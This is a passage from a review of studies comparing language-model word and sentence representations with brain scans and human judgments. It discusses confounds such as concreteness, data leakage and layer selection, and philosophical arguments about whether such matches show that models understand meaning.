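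The models' distances correlated with these judgments at 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 for the larger of two BERT models, 0.24 for the smaller one and 0.14 for GPT-2. The researchers then tried to remove concreteness from the vectors. They trained a regression on several hundred other words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness rating, and subtracted the predicted part from the vectors of the 40 nouns. The correlations fell by 20.6% on average. Word2vec's fell the most, by 26%, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity never lowered a model's correlation by more than 7.6%.

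About four fifths of the match remained after controlling for concreteness, even though the researchers had chosen nouns that varied in concreteness and as little as possible in other ways. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the match as "substantially driven by concreteness". Concreteness accounts for an even smaller share in another calculation, which uses the participants' concreteness ratings. These correlated at 0.53 with the judgments and 0.28 with word2vec. By the partial correlation formula, word2vec would still match the judgments at about 0.47 after controlling for concreteness. Both figures could overstate the remaining match, because both methods remove only what a linear relationship with a single rating can predict.

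For brain responses, the best evidence comes from Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?* They identified the units in two language models that best predicted how concrete a word is, set them to zero, and retrained a regression to predict fMRI responses from the remaining units. In the angular gyrus, the score fell by 0.042 for Gemma2 with 9 billion parameters and by 0.010 for Qwen3 with 8 billion. Removing random units raised the scores slightly. The losses are small compared with the models' original overall scores, which were about 0.56 on one dataset and 0.46 on the other. Some concreteness information also remained, especially in Qwen3, whose concreteness estimates still correlated with human ratings at 0.66, down from 0.74. The correlation for Gemma2, which had the larger drop in brain score, fell from 0.47 to 0.19.

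In an earlier study, *The Fluidity of Concept Representations in Human Brain Signals*, Hendrikx and Beinborn (2020) tested whether models match the brain better for one kind of word than the other. They used scans that Pereira and colleagues had made of people seeing 180 words in context, and labelled 69 of the words concrete and 63 abstract. In three brain regions, a program could learn to distinguish the two kinds using the responses of more than three quarters of the participants. But when another program sorted the responses into two groups without any labels, both groups had about the same proportion of abstract words as the whole list. The responses therefore carry some information about concreteness but are not mainly organised by it.

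Hendrikx and Beinborn then compared the responses with GloVe and with vectors from an image-recognition network, separately for concrete and abstract words. Neither kind of word gave a better match. This is weak evidence that concreteness doesn't matter, because all the correlations were so low that a difference would be hard to detect. Separating the words also removes every pair of a concrete and an abstract word, about half of all pairs, and concreteness would produce a match through those pairs.

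The results for the 160 object nouns in Bavaresco and Fernández's study are less open to this objection than the results for the full list, because almost all the object nouns are close to the top of the concreteness scale. Concreteness can therefore explain little of the distance between "hammer" and "lettuce".

### Different properties, similar distances

Researchers can measure concreteness and remove its effect, but they can't do that with a property nobody has thought of. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a property can mislead them. In a hypothetical example, two artificial systems receive a set of birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles, each described by two numbers. The similarities in one system depend on the straight-line distance between two objects, and those in the other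 only on the angle between them. The two systems' similarity tables correlated strongly for birds and bicycles but weakly for dogs and aeroplanes, although neither system had changed.

Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a "mimic effect" and the second a "modulation effect". They found both in real recordings from the visual cortex too. The same thing can happen with nouns. Suppose a brain region responds only to how hard an object is, and a model records only how often the noun occurs near "eat". These scores, out of ten, are invented:

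| Noun | Hardness (brain) | Near "eat" (model) |
|---|---|---|
| hammer | 9 | 0 |
| saw | 8 | 1 |
| celery | 3 | 7 |
| lettuce | 1 | 9 |
| walnut | 7 | 7 |
| pillow | 2 | 1 |

The distance between two nouns is the difference between their scores. For "hammer", "saw", "celery" and "lettuce", the six distances have the same order in the region and the model, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00. The region has no information about food and the model has none about hardness, so this match does not show that the model has captured how the region represents objects. If "walnut" and "pillow" replace "saw" and "celery", the correlation falls to −0.14, because a walnut is hard and edible and a pillow is neither.

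Ordinary lists of nouns contain many words like "hammer" and "lettuce" and few like "walnut" and "pillow". Tools differ from vegetables in dozens of ways, which is why a simple category labelling did so well in the worked example with dogs, cats, hammers and saws. A real correlation of 0.2 also requires much less overlap between the two properties than the 1.00 in this example.

The comparison between Exp48 and the text models has the same problem. Partial correlation can control only for properties that the researcher has measured, and Dujmović and colleagues doubt that it is enough. In a later paper on images, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they recommend choosing stimuli so that the competing properties are no longer correlated. For nouns, this would mean including more words like "walnut", which names a hard food.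 That is possible for hardness and food, but some properties of objects almost always occur together.

Their argument shows that a match between a language model and the brain can mislead, but not that any particular match does. Low scores can also mislead. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed simple networks that compute the same function in different ways. When nothing forced the networks towards one internal arrangement, the RSA correlations between them varied unpredictably. RSA tracked the function the networks compute only when constraints on their representations allowed just one table of similarities.

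### Sentences from the same passage

A match can also result from how researchers test the model. Many studies train a regression on part of the brain data and test it on the rest, so the result depends on how they divide the data. fMRI responses close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, partly because the blood response is slow. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, sentences from the same passage may end up in both. A model can then score well just by giving those sentences similar vectors.

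The most cited study in this field, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, divided its data this way. It compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings and found that GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best. On one dataset, GPT2-XL explained all the variance that a perfect model could have.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, ran a version of this test with a model that has no information about the words. The model gives each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. It predicted fMRI responses from people reading short passages better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

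When the researchers then kept each passage together, so that no test sentence had a neighbour in the training set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed. The early and late layers had scored best with random assignment, but now the middle layers did. The layers' scores under the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A study that assigned sentences at random and reported its best layer would therefore probably have chosen one that scores among the worst when passages are kept together.

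The same team later tested more than 40 models on all three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). When the data are divided so that passages, sentences or stories stay together, the wordless model scores zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score falls but stays significantly above zero, so it does predict something real. But several of the 2021 conclusions no longer held. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain better, and took this as evidence that the brain itself processes language by prediction. With the stricter division, this relation was no longer significant among the models that take context into account.

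Hadidi and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. Their 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, concluded that the interesting connections on these datasets came largely from "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published version adds that many studies avoid these faults. They found eight studies that assigned data at random, and only one of the 28 they reviewed that used other datasets did so. They also point out that larger studies with long stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word match the brain better.

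*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* is one of the eight, so its correlation of 0.95 between brain alignment and model size needs retesting. The smoothed brain responses to the Harry Potter chapter in Li and colleagues' study carry a similar risk.

This fault doesn't affect RSA on a list of separate nouns, because RSA has no training set to leak from. Timing still affects the brain data. If "hammer" always came just before "lettuce", their responses would look too similar. But a language model has no information about the order of the nouns in the scanner, so this would add noise to the brain's distances and would be unlikely to create a match.

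### Sentence length and untrained networks

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained networks predict brain responses surprisingly well, and suggested that the transformer design itself makes a network more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues, however, predicted the responses using only the number of words in each sentence and its position in the passage. When they kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, these two features accounted for 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

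An untrained network can encode a sentence's length and position by accident. Its first layer turns random inputs into numbers that are positive on average, so when the researchers add up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals. GPT-2 also adds to each word a vector that depends only on the word's position. These vectors are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so second sentences, for example, have somewhat similar vectors across passages. Hadidi and colleagues found that, on all three datasets, position and the rate at which words appear accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in the brain responses.

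An untrained model can also match brain responses through repeated words. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) attributes most of what untrained models capture to words that occur in both the regression's training and test data. If "the" has the same random vector every time, the regression can learn the brain's usual response to "the" and apply it to later occurrences.

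In the same study, training improved the scores whatever the model's design. Lin and colleagues found a less favourable result for large models. All these results come from studies that used running text and regression.

Most of these other sources of a match are absent when RSA is applied to single nouns. Each noun appears at the same place in the same template, so sentence length and position hardly vary, and no word occurs in both a training and a test set. An untrained network gives "hammer" a random vector that is no closer to "saw" than to "lettuce".

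Spelling is a possible exception. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and two nouns that share a piece will have more similar vectors even in an untrained network. Nouns with several pieces may also resemble each other, because averaging the pieces' vectors cancels much of what distinguishes each piece. Rarer and longer words tend to have more pieces, and some voxels respond to the length of a printed word, so this resemblance could create a small match unrelated to meaning.

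The best evidence that such effects are small comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. CLAP, the sound-trained model in Bavaresco and Fernández's study, has the same design as BERT and received the same nouns in the same templates, but its correlation with the brain was 0.00. So the transformer design and the way the nouns enter the network were not enough to produce a match on that list. An untrained copy of BERT would be a better control, because the CLAP result may come from a problem specific to that model.

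### Choosing the layer on the test data

Feghhi and colleagues and Hadidi and colleagues both tried every layer of a model and reported the one that scored best on the test data. This gives GPT2-XL an advantage because it has 48 layers to choose from. Simple features accounted for most of GPT2-XL's success even with this advantage, which makes their conclusion safer. The same choice inflates the main result of a study that sets out to show that models resemble brains.

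Unlike sentence length and random assignment, this fault also affects RSA on isolated nouns. RSA fits no weights, but picking the layer with the highest correlation is a small form of fitting. Choosing the layer with some of the nouns and calculating the score with others avoids the problem. Fernandino and colleagues' 320 nouns would allow 160 for each step, leaving 12,720 pairs for the final score. Choosing the layer with half of the participants and scoring it with the other half would be less effective, because a layer that happens to match brain responses to these particular nouns would tend to do so in both groups.

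Searching over layers probably inflated Bavaresco and Fernández's results only slightly. The same search added nothing to CLAP's score, so it is unlikely to account for much of BERT's 0.23.

Researchers must also choose how to combine several word vectors into one, which can matter as much as the choice of layer. On the passage data, Hadidi and colleagues compared models that read only from left to right with models that, like BERT, use the words on both sides. When they used the last word's vector to represent the sentence, the left-to-right models did significantly better in 51% of the comparisons. When they averaged or summed the vectors of all the words, the left-to-right models did significantly better in fewer than 10%. For nouns, the corresponding choices are the template and how to combine word pieces.

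### What remains after the controls

Part of the match seems to come from what the words mean, even on the disputed passage data. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used brain responses to 627 sentences and changed the sentences they gave to the model by scrambling the word order, removing some words or substituting other sentences that were more or less similar in meaning. The meanings of the words, mostly content words such as nouns and verbs, contributed more to the match than the grammar did.

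Kauf and colleagues assigned sentences at random and, according to Hadidi and colleagues, were the only one of the eight teams to say so clearly. Hadidi and colleagues argue that this dataset can't separate meaning from grammar because both correlate with simpler features, such as position and word rate. On these data, those two features accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a model of grammar explained.

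Feghhi and colleagues' results nevertheless support a weaker version of the claim, this time with passages kept together. The table shows how much of trained GPT2-XL's success each set of features accounted for:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| … plus one fixed vector per content word | 81% | 90% |
| … plus the sense of each word in its sentence | 86% | 93% |
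| … plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Fixed word vectors add the most after length and position, and everything that depends on the rest of the sentence adds less than 10 percentage points in each experiment. Critics and defenders therefore agree, at least for these data, that much of what a large model shares with the brain is information about individual words that older models such as GloVe also have. This makes the noun experiments more relevant to the results for whole sentences. It also means that a large model's good score need not come from anything it does better than GloVe. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues more generally that prediction scores are not enough and that researchers should compare a model with such simple baselines before interpreting its score.

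Parra answered a different objection, that any transformer would match the brain regardless of what it had learned, by running the same comparison with three models trained to fill gaps in protein sequences instead of sentences. The match with the brain disappeared. This rules out the idea that the design and training method are enough to produce a match, but it is a weak test because a protein model usually has a vocabulary of about twenty letters for amino acids and can hardly represent an English word.

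The control also doesn't cover the strongest results. All three protein models were BERT-type, and the best language model of that type scored 0.46, compared with 0.65 for a left-to-right version of OPT that had no protein-trained counterpart. Parra used 243 sentences from the same passages as Feghhi and colleagues and describes five splits into 80% training and 20% test data, but doesn't mention whether sentences from the same passage were kept together. The left-to-right models mostly scored best in their last layers. Feghhi and colleagues found high scores in late layers when they assigned sentences to training and test data at random, and lower scores when they didn't.

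*How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) is the broadest check. It reanalysed six fMRI datasets, with 74 participants in total, using a single procedure. The datasets included written sentences, written stories and recorded stories. To reduce leakage between neighbouring moments, Fodor cut the stories into sentences and estimated the response to each one separately. Every model correlated positively and significantly with every dataset, in both regression and RSA. Large language models usually did better than fixed word vectors, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets.

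An earlier version, *Reanalysis of Five fMRI language datasets using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Fodor, 2024), found RSA correlations between 0.02 and 0.10 and little pattern in which transformer did best. Since RSA has no training set, random assignment to training and test sets is unlikely to explain these results. Length and shared words could still contribute, and even a small effect of either could produce correlations this low.

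### The same words in a different order

If word meanings produce much of the match for sentences, the match should get worse when sentences contain the same words but mean different things. *When word order matters*, another study from Melbourne, tested this with 30 people who read 108 sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of an ordinary research scanner. The sentences came in six groups, each with its own core vocabulary. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and the researchers made the rest of that group by adding, replacing or swapping parts. In one variant, the director brought the equipment to the cameraman.

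The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, and 918 of these compare two sentences from the same group. The researchers call these "block diagonal" pairs because they form six square blocks along the diagonal of a table that lists the sentences group by group. They don't include the zeros on the diagonal of an RDM, because each pair compares two different sentences.

Over all 5,778 pairs, every type of model had a positive correlation with the brain's language network, which is easy to achieve because sentences from different groups share few words. Within the groups, the models separated:

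| Model | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | −0.20 |
| Transformers (average) | −0.05 |
| Graph of the relations between the words | 0.05 |
| Word vectors sorted by role in the sentence | 0.07 |

The first model ignores word order, so it treats the cameraman's and the director's versions as identical. Its correlation is negative because the researchers built sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, and brain responses to them differed more than the shared words would suggest. The last model uses GPT-4 to label who did what to whom, then compares the words in each role separately. Models that include sentence structure matched the brain better than transformers, although a correlation of 0.07 is still small.

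Reviewers raised several objections in the study's published reviews. One pointed out that a transformer outscored all the other models when the comparison covered every pair, and that transformers predicted people's ratings of sentence similarity at least as well as the other models did. The best transformer score came from an early layer of Llama 3. Within the groups, most of Llama 3's layers had negative correlations, but two early ones were slightly positive and close to the role-based model. Reporting only the best layer could have led to a different conclusion from the same data.

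Another objection was that the graph model matched the visual cortex best, which suggests that some of its success came from how the sentences look on the screen. To address this, the researchers controlled for activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. This lowered the transformers' scores much more than those of the graph and role-based models, which then both outperformed every transformer, even over all pairs. The results also depend on the measure of similarity, since two ways of comparing the same graphs gave correlations with opposite signs.

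People's ratings of sentence similarity matched the brain responses only weakly, though the ratings came from different people doing a different task. So the result for the 40 German nouns, which was also based on judgments, may not hold for fMRI.

The researchers emphasise that transformers do represent who did what to whom. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar two sentences are, its ratings correlated very highly with people's. A model can therefore use information to answer questions even when that information hardly affects the distances between its vectors.

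## From matching distances to understanding

Li and colleagues first presented the match between models and brain scans as evidence that large models have some understanding of words. For nouns, the argument looks like this:

1. The distances between a person's brain responses to nouns reflect what the nouns mean to that person.
2. A language model's distances between the same nouns match the brain's distances.
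3. Therefore, the model has some of that meaning.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Human ratings of experience (Exp48) predicted the brain's distances in several groups of people, although the scans also reflect the length of a printed word. The second premise is only partly true, since even BERT fell well short of what a perfect model could reach, and concreteness and other confounds probably account for some of its match. A partial match doesn't refute the conclusion, which claims only "some" meaning. The problem with the argument is the step from matching distances to shared meaning.

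### Distances without labels

A table of distances shows only how far apart words such as "hammer" and "saw" are. In the worked example with "dog", "cat", "hammer" and "saw", the model's distances and the brain's distances correlated at 0.49. If we mislabel the brain responses by swapping "dog" with "hammer" and "cat" with "saw", the correlation rises to 0.77. The model's "dog" therefore fits the brain's "hammer" better than the brain's "dog" when we compare only distances.

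With hundreds of nouns, a swap like this is much less likely to fit by accident. But the labels still come from the researcher, who gave the model the word "hammer" and put the same word on the screen. A match shows that the word has similar neighbours in the two systems, but not that the model connects the word to hammers.

A few known labels remove most of the ambiguity. Eight of the 24 ways of labelling the four responses keep the animals together and the tools together. Knowing which response belongs to "dog" reduces the eight to two, and knowing "hammer" as well leaves one.

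Something similar works with real models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with their red-green-blue screen codes. GPT-3 then gave good codes for colour names not among the examples. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take such results as a sign that models trained on text already have the right relations between words and need only a few examples to connect them to the world.

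Colours are an unusually easy case because their relations to each other largely define them. Red is the colour that is closer to orange than to green, and the other colours can be defined in the same way. But someone who knew only the distance between "hammer" and "saw" wouldn't know that a hammer has a heavy head and a handle.

### A common source

The model learned from text that people wrote, and the brain responses also came from people. The two tables of distances could therefore agree because both reflect how people think, even if the model does nothing like thinking. Similarly, a library could use its loan records to calculate distances between its books, counting two books as close if the same people borrow them. These distances would probably agree with readers' opinions about which books are alike, because those opinions influenced the loans, but this wouldn't show that the loan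 records understand the books.

Piantadosi and Hill use the same fact to argue that models can learn meaning from text. Human concepts shaped the text, so a model that learns to predict it may recover some of those concepts, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that a single series of measurements can sometimes be enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that text is a similarly reduced record of how people use concepts. The 1980 result shows that a reduced record can contain more than one might expect, but it doesn't show how much of the meaning of "hammer" is preserved in text.

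Both views predict the correlation, so it can't show which is right. They differ over whether the model uses the inherited relations for anything, and finding that out requires a different kind of evidence.

### Too weak and too strict

GloVe resembles the loan records. It is a fixed table of vectors that can't answer a question or finish a sentence. It still reached about 60% of BERT's score on the 320 nouns, and for words in sentences it matched the language network about as well as several newer models did. If matching brain responses is enough to show some understanding, then GloVe has some understanding.

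One could accept this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that Piantadosi and Hill count the agreement between simple word vectors and human ratings as support for their view. But a model could then have "some understanding" of a word without being able to do anything with it, and that is not what most people mean when they ask whether a model understands.

Some models that are much better with words also score lower on the test. LLaVA can hold a conversation about a photograph, but it matched the brain less well than the older VisualBERT. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that their models differ in size, design, training goal and amount of data, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the differences in score. Whatever the cause, a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks understanding.

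We don't know whether today's best models would score higher or lower. These studies need access to a model's layers, so they use open models. The newest in Bavaresco and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The researchers say that testing the latest models was not crucial for their goals, which is fair for a comparison of training on text with training on images. But without those models, the results provide little evidence about understanding in current AI.

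### Arguing backwards from a match

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the usual argument. They reconstruct it as follows: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore, it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they doubt that anyone really believes the first premise.

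They point to how researchers treat failures. An image classifier may label a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, a mistake no person would make. If correlating with people implied doing what people do, this mistake would prove that the classifier does not correlate with people. Researchers usually say instead that the classifier needs better training or a different design.

Guest and Martin think the "if" sentence is the wrong way round. A model that does what people do can reasonably be expected to correlate with human data, but inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is a fallacy known as affirming the consequent. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Examining the microchip won't teach anyone how the clockwork works.

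This refutes the claim that a match proves understanding, but a match could still be evidence of understanding. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models without understanding would also match. Suppose that 90% of models with human-like noun meanings would match the brain significantly, and so would 80% of models that have only learned word statistics. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely should be only 53% confident, after seeing a match, that the model has human-like noun meanings. These numbers are invented, but GloVe's success suggests that the real percentage for models that have only learned word statistics is high.

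With the same numbers, a failure to match would lower the probability from 50% to 33%, so failures would be more informative than successes. But a model can score badly on the noun data because the scans are noisy, or because the researchers took the vectors from the wrong layer or used an unsuitable sentence. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, a review of models that predict brain activity, therefore goes too far for these data when it treats a lack of predictive ability as a clear sign that a model is not equivalent to the brain.

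### What counts as meaning

How strongly a match suggests understanding also depends on what meaning is, which researchers disagree about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

On one view, a word's meaning depends on its connection to things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill summarise a thought experiment that Bender and Koller used in 2020 to defend this view. An octopus listens in on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it find one, because it has never learned which objects the words refer to. This would be true even if its distances between "coconut" and other words perfectly matched those in a human brain.

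Bender and Koller also argue that using language involves communicative intent, meaning that a speaker wants to achieve something by speaking. Distances between nouns are not evidence for or against such intent. Without relying on the brain data, Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's words come from structured internal states, which they regard as a kind of intended meaning, and that large models probably do some implicit planning.

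Piantadosi and Hill also question whether reference is essential to meaning. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They argue that we couldn't have considered every possible referent even for "postage stamp", since a future stamp might be microscopic or exist only online. These examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but they are less convincing for "hammer", because someone who knew everything people write about hammers but couldn't pick one out of a toolbox would lack something important.

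Another defense of models accepts that reference matters. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been in contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's text may inherit reference in much the same way. If they are right, a model's "hammer" refers to hammers because of the word's history, regardless of how well the model matches the brain.

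### Meaning as conceptual role

A match matters most under the theory that Piantadosi and Hill favour, which holds that a word's meaning depends mainly on its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to others. For example, a postage stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that research on meaning should look at how a system's internal states relate to each other, and they cite representational similarity analysis as a way to do this.

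They also cite brain imaging studies in which the models trained on the most text matched the brain best. One is the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, whose scores are weaker support than they seemed in 2022 because of how the study divided its data.

Conceptual role involves more than distance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role theory has traditionally also required sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine. Piantadosi and Hill use f = ma to illustrate how concepts can get their meaning from each other. An RDM of "force", "mass" and "acceleration" contains only three pairwise distances, which would also be compatible with the false equation m = fa.

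Similarly, a small distance between "hammer" and "nail" doesn't show which of them hits the other. The models in the experiment with the cameraman and the director may well have had information about who did what to whom, but that information hardly affected the distances between their vectors. So even if the theory is right, comparing distances tests only a small part of a concept's role, and a model could do badly on that part while handling the rest well.

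### Structure that does some work

Coelho Mollo and Millière give less weight to matching structure. They use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world when the model has processed only text. They distinguish five kinds of grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for. The other four connect it to perception and movement, to other words, to what speakers have in common, or to a store of knowledge. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the others link one representation to another without explaining how any of them comes to be about the world.

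A match with the brain has the same limitation, because it is a similarity between two sets of representations. The person's representation of "hammer" may well be about hammers, but resembling it doesn't make the model's representation about hammers too. Newman's objection is that some matching structure is always easy to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept evidence that models trained on text reflect the structure of the world to some extent, for example by encoding where cities are. They think this structure can contribute to grounding, but only together with other conditions.

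They take two conditions from mainstream theories of representation. The first is that the internal state carries information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The second, associated with the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that some system uses the state to find out about that thing. Smoke doesn't represent fire unless some system uses it this way.

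The second condition is a suitable history. Certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. This history gives them a function that they can fail to perform, so unlike smoke, they can be wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that some language models meet both conditions. A model can get information about hammers from text written by people who use them, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. The history comes from further training in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about hammers, on this account it is about hammers.

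In a later post about their paper, they also suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough, mainly in narrow domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect which moves they predict.

This account and the brain scores don't favour the same models. BERT scored best in the experiment with 320 nouns, but it never had the kind of training that Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies on most. Ren and colleagues found that further training of this general kind raised the scores of Meta's models only slightly. On this account, a model's internal states could also be about things in the world without corresponding to human concepts. Those states would have meaning even though they matched the brain poorly.

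Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that their conditions are enough for understanding, and they say explicitly that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Li and colleagues give matching structure more credit. They argue that structural similarity can ground content if the relations "serve a purpose" for the system, an idea they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. This is close to Shea's requirement. It also means that the correlation is not enough without evidence that the model and the brain each use their own distances. Such evidence is hard to get for the brain.

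### Embodied cognition

Theories of embodied or grounded cognition, like the experiential theory behind Exp48, hold that a concept consists partly of activity in the brain's systems for perception, movement and emotion. If so, a text-only model whose distances match the brain's reproduces the relations between concepts but not what the concepts are made of. The good results for Exp48 fit these theories, although Exp48 has the advantage of using ratings from people.

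Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that giving a language model senses would not be enough for its words to refer to things. In it, implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "hammer" with the sight, weight and sound of hammers, but like a language model, it would have learned only from recordings that other beings produced. A supporter of embodied cognition could reply that the network would still have most of what a text-only model lacks, and the thought experiment doesn't show otherwise.

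These theories have trouble with words for things that people can't perceive. Ulrich, Harpaintner and colleagues (2025) tested one possible solution in *Indirect experiential grounding*. People may learn how the language patterns of familiar words correspond to sights and movements, then apply the same correspondence to words they know only from language. If so, brain areas for vision and movement should reflect the distances between such words in a text model.

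The researchers scanned 25 graduate psychologists and 26 psychology students as they read abstract terms from psychology, such as "flashback" and "melancholy". Each term appeared for 0.4 seconds among made-up words, and participants pressed a button only when a word was made up, so they were never asked to picture anything, unlike the participants in many noun experiments. The researchers compared the distances between 58 terms in word2vec with the distances between the responses to them in small regions throughout the brain.

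Word2vec matched the responses in a large area at the back of the brain and in some areas linked to movement. Of the voxels that matched, 84.4% were in areas that responded when the same people looked at pictures, and 9.0% were in areas that responded when they squeezed a ball. The match was about as good for students as for graduates, who had more practical experience with the concepts. This suggests that the match did not depend on direct experience, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

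The link to vision is less specific than the 84.4% suggests. The picture task compared looking at objects with looking at a small cross. This comparison picks out a very large part of the visual system, including areas that respond to printed words. A match in these areas is evidence about meaning only to the extent that the analysis rules out similarities in how the words look.

Ulrich and colleagues say that earlier studies of concrete nouns found matches with text models mainly in brain areas that combine several kinds of information, and less in areas for perception and movement. Their own result may therefore not apply to a concrete noun like "hammer". They also acknowledge that fMRI can't show whether the visual and motor areas are needed to understand the terms, and that they did not test how people would extend the correspondence to new words.

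If the explanation is correct, it helps account for how people understand words they have only read about. It doesn't follow that word2vec understands them too. People can learn the correspondence because they have seen and handled many of the things they have words for, while word2vec has no such experience.

### Training a model to match the brain badly

All the results so far are correlations. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened instead, training models to predict brain activity badly and then testing how well they still handled language. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, along with scans of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from a radio show.

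Each model received two kinds of training at once. In one, it continued to predict words, so that it wouldn't lose its general ability. In the other, an added component learned to predict the voxels from the model's vectors, while the rest of the model learned to make that prediction harder. The usual trick is to reverse the sign of the training signal as it passes from the added component back into the model. Formally, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

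L = 0.1 × L_lm + 10 × L_ba

L_lm measures the errors in predicting words and L_ba the errors in predicting the brain responses. The reversal applies only to the second.

The control models went through the same procedure with the brain images shuffled, so the images no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva kept only cases where the two models predicted words about equally well and the first was significantly worse at predicting the brain. For BERT and the Harry Potter data, this left six of the eight participants.

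They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on the model's vectors to detect some property of language, such as whether a sentence like "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. The control models did significantly better than the models trained away from the brain, averaged over all combinations of model and scans.

Among individual models, the difference was significant for BERT and Llama, but not for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent, and the training had reduced its match with the brain by less. The control models also did better on average in each of five areas, including grammar and meaning, but none of these differences was significant on its own.

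Because the researchers changed the models, this is better evidence about cause than a correlation. It shows that at least some of the information that lets these models predict the scans also helps them with language tasks. Merlin and Toneva also suggest that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the design can't establish this.

The control is a problem because shuffled images have no systematic relation to the text, so the added component has little to learn and the rest of the model has little information to remove. The two models therefore had the same kind of training but lost different amounts of information. Responses to a story depend on word meaning and grammar, but also on simple features such as the rate at which words appear. A model that loses information about any of these will probably do worse on language tests, whether or not the information is specific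 to brains. Some of the tests concern sentence length, which Feghhi and colleagues had found to predict brain responses.

A better control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that does not help predict the scans. If the models trained away from the brain still did worse, the case that the information shared with the brain is especially important would be stronger.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain better, and these did better than the control models in every combination of model and scans. But the original models, without this training, did better than the brain-trained ones in some combinations, so the benefit is less consistent than the comparison with the controls suggests.

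The experiment also used running text, regression and tests of mostly grammatical and semantic categories, so it provides little evidence about nouns specifically. In a version for nouns, researchers would change a model until the distances between its representations of "hammer", "saw" and "lettuce" no longer matched the brain's. They would remove a similar amount of other information from a control model, then ask both models what hammers are for.
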